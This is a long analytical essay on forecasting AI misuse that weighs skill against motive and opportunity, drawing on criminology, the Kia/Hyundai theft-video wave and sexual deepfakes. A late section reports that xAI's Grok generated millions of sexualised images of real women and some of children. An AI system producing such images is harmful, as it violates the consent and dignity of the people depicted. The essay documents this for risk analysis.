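# Motivation and target choice as the bottleneck in forecasts of AI misuse

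## Skill, motive and opportunity: what a forecast of misuse has to assume

Forecasts of AI misuse are estimates of how much extra harm people will do because AI systems help them. AI companies, governments and independent researchers make these forecasts, mostly to decide which models need safeguards. The harms range from fraud and computer intrusion to biological weapons. Forecasters usually start by measuring *uplift*, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful act, compared with the tools they had before. A chatbot that talks a novice through a laboratory procedure or writes a fraudster's emails gives uplift. But the people who commission forecasts mostly want to know the *offending rate*, which is the number of attempts at a given offence per year in a given population, whether or not they succeed.

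Forecasts of misuse often move from "the model helps people do X" to "more X will happen" without stating the inference, because it seems so natural. The inference holds if lack of ability was what kept people from doing X, but not if hardly anyone wanted to do it, it was never profitable, or there were no worthwhile targets within reach. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the direct inference from "more capable AI" to "greater danger" and ask for a separate argument at every step between an initiating failure and a catastrophe. They are writing about human extinction, but the same requirement is just as reasonable for forecasts of smaller harms such as password theft.

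Some writers hold that ability is the main limit on misuse. The best-known statement of this view is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the world has been fairly safe because the two seldom occur in the same person. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague, and an AI system with the knowledge of a trained virologist would remove that protection. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says more bluntly that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if it were not. If that is right, making attacks easier would lead to more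 of them even if nothing else made people more inclined to cause harm.

The opposing view is that motive, profit or opportunity is the main limit on misuse. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, also from early 2026, David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, says there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to do it, and "They're busy." The article adds that American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. For crimes committed for money, the same argument applies to profit. A ransomware gang earns nothing from victims who refuse to pay, however good its software.

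Each side is making a claim about the *binding constraint*, the only requirement (out of skill, cost, profit, opportunity and intent) that would lead to more offences if it were eased. There is no reason to expect this constraint to be the same for every offence.

### The offender's decision

Rational-choice criminology treats an offence as a decision that a person reaches by comparing it with the alternatives. The economic version dates from 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original paper, assumes that a person commits an offence if the utility they expect from it (how much the outcome is worth to them) exceeds what they could get by using their time and other resources elsewhere. Some people become criminals, on this account, because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, and not because their basic motivation does. Becker writes the expected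 utility of an offence as

*EU* = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment converted into money, *Y* the income from the offence and *U* the function that turns income into utility. The income is "monetary plus psychic", so revenge or excitement counts alongside cash.

Becker's formula has no separate term for skill. A forecast of AI misuse needs one, so it helps to add a chance of failure and a cost of effort and, to keep the arithmetic simple, to suppose that the person neither likes nor dislikes risk. That person offends if

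*sY* − *c* − *pf* > *V*

- *s* is the chance, as the person sees it, that the attempt succeeds;
- *Y* is what success is worth to them, in money and in satisfaction;
- *c* is the cost of trying, including time, equipment and whatever they must learn first;
- *p* is the chance, again as they see it, of conviction;
- *f* is the punishment, in money terms;
- *V* is the value of the best other use of the same time, legal or illegal.

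Uplift changes *s* and *c*. It may also raise or lower *p*, since someone who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a crime can leave a record with the company that runs it.

Suppose the prize from a crime is $5,000, the effort costs $500, the expected punishment is $1,000 (a 10% chance of losing $10,000) and an evening of honest work would bring in $300. With a 20% chance of success, the person expects to lose $500 and does not attempt the crime. An AI system that doubles the chance to 40% turns the expected loss into a gain of $500, which beats the $300, so the person now attempts it. If the prize were only $1,000, the same person would expect to lose $500 even if success were certain, so no increase in *s*, the chance of success, would change the decision.

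The person in the first version is a *marginal offender*, someone so nearly undecided that a small change in cost, risk or reward would change their decision. How much the offending rate changes when AI makes an offence easier depends on how many such people there are, and we can't infer that number from a measurement of uplift.

A general formula for offences leaves out most of what a burglar or a swindler thinks about. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, introduced the idea of choice-structuring properties, the particular opportunities, costs and benefits of a kind of crime, such as whether it means facing the victim, how much planning it takes and how soon the money arrives. Clarke and Cornish (1985) had already argued that a model of offending can be incomplete and still good enough for policy, provided that it deals with one form of crime at a time and treats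 becoming involved in crime separately from deciding to commit a particular offence. This separation matters for AI because a tool may lead an existing fraudster to choose a different fraud without turning any honest person into a fraudster. A forecaster who counts only new offenders would miss that effect.

The victim plays only a small part in both accounts. In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson gave the victim a larger part in their routine activity theory. They argued that a predatory crime happens only when a motivated offender and a suitable target coincide with the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone or anything whose presence would prevent the attack. A neighbour at the window can be a guardian and, if the theory is extended to computers, so can a spam filter. Crime can therefore rise while the number of people who want to offend stays the same,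 because more houses stand empty during the day or because valuables become light enough to carry off. In what follows, *opportunity* combines the target and the missing guardian, and means a reachable target that is worth attacking and inadequately protected.

Security practitioners use much the same three categories. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority names capability, opportunity and motivation as the necessary precursors of malign behaviour by insiders. The paper compares this guidance with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI system that might itself act like a treacherous employee. It finds that the safety case addresses capability and opportunity but contains little on motivation. Forecasts about human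 offenders can easily neglect motivation too.

### From one decision to expected harm

Summed over a population, the decisions give a quantity that a forecaster can try to estimate. Expected harm per year is

*H* = *N* × *r* × *a* × *q* × *D*

where *N* is the number of people able to commit the act, *r* is the *intent rate* (the share of those people who attempt it in a year), *a* is the number of attempts each of them makes, *q* is the share of attempts that succeed and *D* is the average damage per success. The first three multiplied together are the offending rate.

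Published forecasts have this general shape. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts with the number of people able to make a virus and calculates step by step to the number of deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) converts estimates of what AI adds to an attacker's capabilities into a multiple of total risk. Because the terms multiply, modest changes compound, and raising each of the five terms by 20% makes *H* about two and a half times as large.

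Capability tests measure part of this chain. A typical uplift trial gives some novices an AI system and others only the internet, then compares how many complete the same task. Transformer describes one by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted five biology laboratory tasks with or without a chatbot from mid-2025. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is dated, but the design is still standard and has the same limits. It helps estimate *N*, and *q* to the extent that the task resembles actual misuse, but not *r*, because participants attempt the task at the researchers' request. Anthropic conceded a similar point when it released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, saying it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real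 world uplift".

The number of attempts per person, *a*, is easy to overlook. AI could raise the offending rate without changing who offends, by letting a practised offender do in an afternoon what used to take a month. A trial with novices doesn't measure this effect, because it tests only whether AI creates new offenders.

Every term also depends on which offender the forecaster is considering. An article in TIME criticizes the field for fixating on one type of offender, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and paying far less attention to other scenarios. An estimate of *r* for that offender can't be used for an extortion gang or a government.

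### A population of one million

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000, 100 people want to commit some offence and 1%, or 10,000 people, have the skill to do it. If skill and motive are independent, so that those who want to offend are as likely as anyone else to be skilled, one of the 100 can act. If an AI system then raises the skilled share to 10%, ten of them can. The skilled share and the number of offenders both rise tenfold, so the inference from "helps people do X" to "more X will happen" holds in this case.

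It works because lack of skill was the only obstacle. Suppose only five suitable targets exist and each can suffer the offence once a year. The count then rises from one to five, and the other five people, willing and now able, have nothing to attack. Or suppose the offence does not pay. The hundred would happily take the proceeds, but *Y* is so low that the inequality fails at any level of skill, so nobody offends before or after gaining the skill.

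Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it changes the answer more than any other adjustment. In every row of the table below, the AI system raises the skilled share of the whole population from 1% to 10% by giving the skill to one in eleven of the people who lacked it, whatever they want to do with it. The rows differ only in how many of the hundred were skilled to begin with. The last column shows the forecast made by measuring the intent rate among skilled people before the change and applying it to the larger skilled population afterwards.

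| Skill among the 100 before AI | Offenders before | Offenders after | Forecast using the old intent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, same as everyone | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 (negative correlation) | 0.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 (positive correlation) | 50 | 54.5 | 500 |

With a negative correlation, offences rise from one a decade to about nine a year, while a forecaster who carried over the old intent rate would have expected one a year. With a positive correlation, the tenfold rise in the number of skilled people adds only 9% to the number of offenders, because most of the would-be offenders who were going to acquire the skill already had it. The same forecaster would expect 500 offenders in a population where only 100 people want to offend. In both cases the forecaster wrongly treats *r* as a fixed property of people with the skill, when those who newly acquire it may be quite unlike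 those who already had it.

Amodei's argument is a claim that, for mass killing, the world looks like the negative row. The kind of person who could release a plague, in Amodei's sketch, has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The inequality shows why that might be so. Skills that are useful for a terrible crime are often useful for a good job, which raises *V*, and a person with a career loses more on conviction, which raises *f*. An AI system that supplies the skill and not the career leaves both low. (If it also improved the person's legal prospects, *V* would rise too, and some of the effect would cancel.)

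Thousands of people gain relevant training through biology PhDs every year, and almost none of them attack anyone, which is good evidence that skilled people seldom want to. It is no evidence about unskilled people, because the record would look the same whether motive is scarce among everyone or only among the trained.

The biographies of past offenders also leave open whether ability and motive are negatively correlated. Many terrorists have been fairly well educated, which looks like a positive correlation. Amodei replies that if a successful attack demands great ability, those who succeed will have it almost by definition, however rare the motive is among able people. This is logically correct, and in the table's negative row, too, every offender before the change is skilled. But the reply only removes evidence against a negative correlation. The case for one still rests largely on a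 comparison with crimes such as school shootings, which take little ability and which people do commit.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, models a biological attack as a chain of steps. In the model, weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and an actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power. When there are many steps, weak actors nearly always fail at one of them, so any attack that does occur is likely to come from a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source because there are so many of them. The model includes only actors who are already trying to carry out an attack, so it describes how ability affects the success of attempts but not how many attempts there are.

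For other offences the positive row is more plausible. People who want to break into computers tend to learn how, because learning takes few resources and is part of the fun. Most of the motivated people therefore already have the skill, and a tool that helps the average person helps few of them.

The same self-selection can apply to the AI system. The table assigns skill at random, but people who want to offend will look for help. If all hundred seek out the tool and it works for every one of them, there will be 100 offenders in every row, though a test on ordinary volunteers might still show that only a tenth of people can do the task. Or they may benefit less from the tool than the volunteers do, if they lack patience. Amodei accepts this second possibility, and says the best objection to the biological case is the gap between what models could do for bad actors and how inclined those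 actors are to use them.

Amodei replies that a motive need only materialise once. The force of that reply depends entirely on *D*. Nine more shoplifters a year in a population of a million would hardly show in the crime statistics, but even a fraction of one more offender is too many if the act could kill millions. So a sceptic about motive can be right that uplift will hardly change the offending rate and still be wrong about whether the model needs safeguards.

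### Substitution, and motives that depend on ease

So far each person has only had to decide whether to commit one offence, but real offenders can choose among several. *Displacement* occurs when offenders switch to another target, place or method because the first has become harder or less rewarding. It affects the inequality through *V*, since the best alternative to a crime may be another crime.

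Geoffrey Barnes describes an older, "hydraulic" conception of crime in which something close to compulsion drives offenders, so blocking one outlet merely diverts them to another. If that were true in general, safeguards on one AI system would do little more than send misusers to other systems. The notion of choice-structuring properties is partly a reply to this picture. A shoplifter deterred by new cameras will not necessarily take up armed robbery, which takes a different kind of nerve and carries a different sentence. In *Displacement*, a review of the empirical literature, Hesseling reports that offenders are most likely to switch when they already know the alternative targets or when the new crime shares the properties that made the old one attractive. Several forms of displacement can operate at once, which makes the size of the effect harder to establish, and some of the researchers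 Hesseling cites suspect that its size, or even its existence, may be impossible to confirm.

Displacement also moves offenders towards methods that AI has made easier. If fraudsters switch from phone calls to AI-written email, AI-assisted fraud rises steeply from zero, while the total number of frauds may not change. Anyone who counts only offences involving AI will report a wave of new crime. The harm that uplift adds is the rise in the new method minus the fall in the methods it replaced, and the figure for the fall is usually harder to find.

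The number of people who want to offend, a hundred in this example, can also change. *Intent* means willingness to attempt a particular harmful act given what the person believes about its difficulty, reward and risk, so a change in difficulty can change intent. Suppose another 400 people in the million would commit the offence if it took an evening but not if it took three months of study. When the AI system cuts the work to an evening, 500 people are willing, and with 10% of them able, there are 50 offenders instead of one. Righetti's forecast allows for something like this. In its scenario with AI help, the share who try doubles for the two less specialised of its three groups of people.

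Making an offence easier can also reduce its reward, *Y*. When part of the reward is admiration for doing something difficult, offenders gain less of it if a tool will do the difficult part for anyone who asks. And when many offenders pursue the same few victims, each can expect to gain less.

### Impulse, status and ideology

Many crimes do not look like the result of a calculation. A drunk who throws a punch has not compared *c* with *V*. Teenagers steal to impress their friends, and people who kill for a cause may count their own deaths as a gain. Becker's psychic income can account for the last two motives, but if any motive can be added to *Y* after the event, the inequality fits every crime and so cannot predict any. Amodei notes in a footnote that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and copied one another, and that in the 1990s and 2000s mass shootings became more common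 and serial killing less so. Amodei attributes the change to imitation, not to new technology. The change can be described as a shift in *Y*, but a forecaster in 1980 could not have predicted it from the inequality.

The reply to these critics is that the model assumes much less than they think. Becker disclaims perfect knowledge and "lightning-fast calculation". The model predicts the number of offences, not any offender's state of mind. If an offence becomes harder, more expensive or riskier and nothing else changes, some people who were only just willing to commit it will no longer do so. For example, a thief who has never thought about prison still takes an unlocked car over a locked one.

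Becker's paper cites some evidence for the prediction from early studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes across American states. Offences were less common where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In the model, that larger effect implies that offenders enjoy risk, since a higher chance of a proportionately lighter sentence leaves the expected loss the same and only makes the gamble less extreme. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because high crime may overwhelm a state's police and courts and so lower the share of offenders they convict. That would produce the same correlation with the causation reversed.

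Under the model, if impulse governs an offence, it makes sense to look at delay before skill. Amodei notes that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, even with an AI system walking them through it. Shortening the process from six months to three could have no effect on such people, even if shortening it to ten minutes could have a large one.

Responsiveness at the margin shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Estimating the size requires comparing the number of offences before and after a barrier fell, so the offences must be common enough for a meaningful count. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, against a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks, and that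 this makes it very hard to say whether a lack of knowledge has been stopping people.

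## Car theft after the Kia and Hyundai videos: a skill barrier removed

In the United States, the skill barrier to stealing certain Kia and Hyundai cars fell within a couple of years as short videos taught viewers how to do it. Thefts of those cars multiplied, and car theft is common enough for such changes to be measured. AI played no part in this, but crime statistics rarely come so close to an experiment in which many people suddenly learn a criminal skill.

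The cars lacked an engine immobiliser, an electronic device that stops a car from starting unless the right key is present. In model year 2015, immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia models in the United States, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models, according to *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) traces the videos to teenagers in Milwaukee, who began filming their own thefts in 2021. The videos became popular nationally in June 2022. Google searches for "Kia boys", the teenagers' name for themselves, jumped at the start of that month, while searches for "Kia thefts" began to climb only a month later. This suggests that people were looking for the videos before they were reacting to a crime wave.

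### Theft claims before and after

The best national series comes from insurers. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) counts theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for one year. The average rate for all makes, model years 2011–22, stayed below three in every month from 2019 to 2024. Hyundais and Kias were close to that average before 2020, but their rate rose from mid-2020 until mid-2023. The rate peaked above 37 among the cars that the manufacturers later listed as eligible for a software fix.

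The flaw was much older than the thefts. Some of these cars dated from 2011 and had been on American roads for most of a decade without being any more attractive to thieves than other cars. The number of people who knew about the vulnerable cars jumped in 2021 and 2022, though the supply of those cars did not.

Police figures show the same divergence. In Philadelphia, thefts of most of the ten most commonly stolen models doubled between 2019 and 2022, while Hyundai thefts grew by more than 400% and Kia thefts by more than 700% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026), which uses 23 years of Los Angeles police records, reports that the two makes together rose from about 3% of stolen vehicles in 2015–2019 to about 17% in 2021–2022. Of the Kias and Hyundais stolen there in the later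 period, 94% were from model years 2011–2021, when most of these models had no standard immobiliser.

### What the comparison between models identifies

Rollins obtained monthly police counts of car thefts in 60 large cities from January 2021 to August 2023, with Kias and Hyundais separated from all other cars. Rollins then used difference-in-differences, comparing the proportional change in Kia and Hyundai thefts after the videos spread with the change in other thefts over the same months. By this measure, Kia and Hyundai thefts rose to about seven and a half times their earlier level, from roughly 10 a month in the average city to 75. This amounted to about 64,000 extra thefts in 15 months. The sample excludes Milwaukee, Los Angeles and Denver, where thefts of these cars had risen sharply before June 2022.

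Weaker policing or higher unemployment should raise thefts of Hondas as well as Kias, so the comparison removes their effect. It isolates the effect of whatever changed in June 2022 for Kias and Hyundais alone, provided the two series would otherwise have kept moving together, as they had for the previous 17 months.

Switching between makes is a harder problem, because thieves who took Kias instead of Hondas would raise this measure without raising total theft. Rollins therefore also compares cities whose residents have many Facebook friends in the Milwaukee area with cities whose residents have few. Kia and Hyundai thefts rose about 54% more in the well-connected cities. Thefts of other cars also rose about 20% more there, when switching should have made them fall. Some of the new thieves may have moved on to other makes, or the police may have been too stretched to deter anyone. In a larger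 sample of 825 police departments, total vehicle theft rose 22% more in the well-connected places by the end of 2022, and no other broad category of crime fell. Most of the wave therefore seems to have been additional crime.

### The general rise in car theft after 2020

The videos don't explain the whole rise in American car theft, because thefts were already increasing before the videos became popular. *Changes in Crime Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) followed 29 American cities and found that thefts were at their usual level until the summer of 2020, then climbed. For the rest of that year, they exceeded the seasonal norm by 115 per 100,000 people, about a fifth of the 2018–19 average. In Los Angeles, the steepest increase began earlier, in August 2019.

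A rise of a fifth can't explain a sevenfold one, but the pandemic could have contributed indirectly by making more people willing to steal a car, who then took the easiest ones. That may well describe part of 2020 and 2021, when Kia's share of thefts in Los Angeles was already growing and thieves were probably learning of the flaw by word of mouth. But a general increase in willingness is a poor explanation for a rise that began in June 2022, the month the videos took off, and was larger where people have more friends in Milwaukee. Cities with ties to Milwaukee may resemble it in other ways, such as income, but Rollins reports that the difference remains after adjusting for several such factors.

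### Who the new thieves were and what they wanted

The new offenders were young. Before June 2022, the median age at arrest for vehicle theft was 31. Afterwards, arrests in the well-connected cities rose relative to the others by 27% among minors, 33% among people aged 18 to 25 and 13% among those aged 26 to 30. Arrests did not detectably change among people aged 31 to 35. These estimates are noisy, especially the one for minors. In Milwaukee, over half of the car thieves police caught were children, according to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), which also cites the US road-safety regulator's count of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths from the wave of thefts.

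Figures for people caught may exaggerate teenagers' role, since inexperienced thieves are probably easier to catch. Criminologists who spoke to Fortune (2023) were wary of police accounts on this point. The problem affects Rollins's comparison less, because it assumes only that any change in the chance of catching a 17-year-old was the same in both groups of cities.

Money does not seem to have been the main attraction, since the cars were fairly cheap and losing value. If the new thieves had mostly wanted vehicles for robberies or drug dealing, those offences should have risen too, but they did not. The clearest increase outside vehicle theft was in vandalism, which probably reflects failed break-ins. Some thieves may have used the cars for other crimes, but too few did so to affect the totals. The remaining explanation is joyriding and the attention that came from filming it, which police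 call "performance crime". Rollins infers this motive from the ages of those arrested and the lack of evidence for any other. Young people also watch more of these videos, so it is unclear from the data how much of their involvement reflects greater exposure and how much a greater taste for risk.

In terms of the decision inequality, the videos raised the chance of success and made the method easier to learn, but they also raised the reward, because thieves could now show off a stolen Kia to an audience. The rise in thefts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of skill. A chatbot that explained the method privately would provide the skill without the audience, so its effect would probably be smaller, though it might still be considerable. Jobanputra and colleagues note that the wave in Los Angeles began before the social media trend was widely known, although experienced thieves may account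 for much of that early rise.

### The Dutch immobiliser: the same barrier going up

It seems likely that plenty of teenagers would always have driven someone else's car if it were easy, and that immobilisers had made it hard. The videos probably didn't create the wish to do it. The best evidence for this comes from the European Union, which required an immobiliser in every new car sold from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used the rule to estimate the device's effect on car theft in the Netherlands.

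The study used records of every car stolen in the country from 1995 to 2008 and calculated theft rates for 24 models by calendar year and car age. Manufacturers made the immobiliser standard at different times between 1995 and 1998, so the study could separate the device's effect from those of age, calendar year, model and year of manufacture. Allowing for age was necessary because protected cars were newer and a car's age affects its risk of theft. The rule also applied to all new cars, whatever their risk of theft, so the cars with immobilisers were not simply the ones whose owners worried most.

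The paper reports that the immobiliser cut a car's theft risk by 72%, that the risk for older cars without one rose by 26%, and that the net reduction was 46%. Those figures are regression coefficients on the logarithm of the theft rate, so reading them as percentages overstates the falls. When the coefficients are converted to percentages, a car with an immobiliser was about 51% less likely to be stolen than a comparable car without one in the same period. Its risk was about 37% lower than that of unprotected cars before the change, while the risk for the remaining unprotected cars was about 30% higher than before.

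The last of these figures, the displacement, matters a good deal in the early years. If half the cars on the road have immobilisers and all began with the same risk, a 37% fall for one half and a 30% rise for the other reduce total theft by only about 3%. The full benefit comes as the old cars are scrapped. But the displacement estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no displacement to about twice the estimate. Van Ours and Vollaard saw no sign of a move to motorcycle theft, which declined throughout the period.

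The protection was about twice as strong for small, cheap cars as for larger, more expensive ones. Dutch police investigators likewise said that the device mostly stopped people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out, while professionals found other means, such as stealing the keys. About ten years later, thieves learned to defeat the immobiliser electronically, but the technique took preparation and technical knowledge that occasional thieves lacked. These occasional thieves are the *marginal offenders* of the theory, and in the Netherlands they largely gave up when stealing a car took more effort. The American videos showed a method as easy as hot-wiring to young people who had grown up after hot-wiring stopped working on most new cars.

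### The software update and the decline

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update that prevents the engine from starting without the key if the driver locked the car with the key fob. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated cars with eligible cars without the update, controlling for model, state, the driver's age and other factors. Theft claims were 46% lower for the updated cars, and claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 52% lower. Owners chose whether to get the update, so part of the gap may be because those who got it were more careful in general.

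Vandalism claims, however, were 50% higher for the updated cars, probably because many would-be thieves still wanted the cars and broke in before discovering that they couldn't start them. The *offending rate* includes failed attempts, so the update reduced offending by less than the fall in thefts suggests.

By December 2024 theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen about 70% from their peak. The update's direct effect can't explain the whole drop. Only about 40% of eligible cars had received it, and even if all of them had, claims would have fallen by only 46%. Claims also fell for cars without the update, especially in late 2024. The institute suggests that thieves had heard about the fix and were leaving even unprotected cars alone. The videos may also have gone out of fashion. In St Paul, Minnesota, thefts fell sharply while they remained high in neighbouring Minneapolis. St Paul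 officials credited prevention and work with young people, according to NCJA, an association of American criminal-justice agencies.

Nationally, vehicle thefts in the first half of 2025 were 23% lower than a year earlier, Claims Journal's *NICB* (2025) reports. But the Hyundai Elantra and Sonata were still the two most stolen models, according to Auto Remarketing's *Vehicle thefts drop 23% in first half of 2025, continuing downward trend*. At the end of 2024, the claim rate for eligible cars was still 10 or 11 per 1,000, several times the average for all makes. A forecast for Los Angeles by Brantingham and colleagues, cited by Jobanputra and colleagues, predicts that thefts of the vulnerable models will stay elevated for at least two decades. Spreading a skill can therefore leave a lasting increase in crime, but offences can still fall a long way while the skill remains available.

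### Why learning the skill was enough

Several features of this crime made instructions unusually effective at increasing it. About six and a half million cars were eligible for the update, and they were parked on ordinary streets. A theft took minutes and needed no accomplice or confrontation with the owner. American police made an arrest in only about 9% of vehicle thefts in 2022, and the risk probably looked even lower to a teenager. Once the videos had explained what to do, someone who already liked the idea faced hardly any other obstacle.

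Even so, few people stole these cars. If a different person had committed each of the 64,000 extra thefts in Rollins's 60 cities, the thieves would still have been well under 1% of the residents. A very low *intent rate* was enough to produce a crime wave because almost anyone could now steal one of these cars, and one person could steal several.

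## Sexual deepfakes: abundant motive and a tool that needs no skill

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. As with the Kia and Hyundai thefts, a skill that few people had became available to almost anyone, but in this case through AI systems.

### From specialist work to a one-line request

People wanted to make sexual fakes long before AI. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) mentions darkroom composites and notes that users of the anonymous forum 4chan asked strangers for Photoshop fakes before they began asking for AI ones.

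Sexual deepfakes appeared in 2017, when Reddit users began using AI to put celebrities' faces onto pornographic videos. Reddit banned their forum in 2018, and a dedicated website, MrDeepFakes, opened a week later. Face-swapping software then required a lot of technical expertise (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*), so few people could make the videos. From 2022, image generators that anyone could download and adapt made most of that expertise unnecessary. Faking a particular person at first took about 20 photographs, and later only one. Websites then packaged the process for people with no technical knowledge, some charging as little as six cents an image.

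The latest development was Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, can address it publicly by replying to a post. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older process into four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. After xAI added image editing to Grok in December 2025, a user could do all four with a single reply to somebody's photograph.

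### Surveys of victims and offenders

Few surveys ask people whether they have made or shared such images, though this would be the most direct way to estimate the *intent rate*. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to offending. Both figures are probably too low, because many victims never learn that an image exists and offenders have good reason to lie. The figures also predate the Grok episode. They can't be converted into an *offending rate* because they give a share of people, not a number of acts per year.

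Survey estimates of how common related abuse is vary about threefold. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational victim survey, reviews three earlier studies in which between 10.7% and 33.2% of respondents said someone had taken intimate pictures of them without consent.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that identifies child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 449,298 such images, and 4,586 of them (1%) were realistic and AI-made, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The AI total including videos was 8,029, which is 14% more than in 2024 according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

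| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made still images | about 7,000 (implied) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports containing AI-made material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the combined number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos grew by 14%, while the number of reports grew by 154% (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Still images alone fell by about a third, then rebounded. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

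Item counts swing like this partly because one offender can generate a large set of pictures of the same child. The counts also include only what analysts find or receive, not what stays on private computers. Some AI images are probably in the other 99%, unrecognized, since many now look like ordinary amateur photographs. Much of the AI material that analysts see requires powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

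The last row of the table, from IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), comes closer to counting victims. It covers Report Remove, a service that helps British children get sexual images of themselves taken down. The child decides whether to call the picture a fake, and the category includes any digital manipulation, with or without AI. The count leaves out children who don't know about the picture or don't know about the service.

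### The Grok episode

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

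The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an 11-day period as sexualised. That extrapolates to about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children, though the figure for children is based on only 101 images. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud analysed another 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. A researcher's count in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) came to about 6,700 an hour over one day, or 160,000 a day, which is fairly close to the 200,000 a day implied by the Times estimate.

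These estimates all count pictures, so they don't show how many people asked for them. The Center counted swimwear as sexual and, as Particle News notes, did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented. Some of its three million pictures may therefore show users who asked for pictures of themselves. On the other hand, the estimates leave out pictures that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

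The fourteenfold jump in output is also a poor measure of *uplift*, because Grok could already edit photographs in the last days of December, before Musk's post. On the 31st, a huge audience learned of the feature from the platform's owner, who treated it as a joke. Like the car-theft videos, the post advertised an easy method and made using it more rewarding.

### Why making it easy was enough

The reward, *Y* in the decision inequality, was probably small for most of these users. Someone with a passing curiosity about a colleague will not spend weeks learning to swap faces but may well type one sentence. If many people have a motive that weak, hardly any of them act until doing so takes almost no effort, and then many do.

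4chan provides the best evidence that people had the motive before they had the skill. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled 1,000 opening posts from a board where users ask for pornographic material, and 86.1% were requests for fakes. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. On the same board, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos over 41 days in early 2026, and requests for people who were not celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities almost three to one. The requesters generally could not make the fakes themselves, so they waited for a small core of producers to make them for free. The most prolific producer made 780. The requesters had a motive and a target and lacked only the skill, so skill was the binding constraint for them. This evidence does not establish how common such people are outside a board devoted to these requests.

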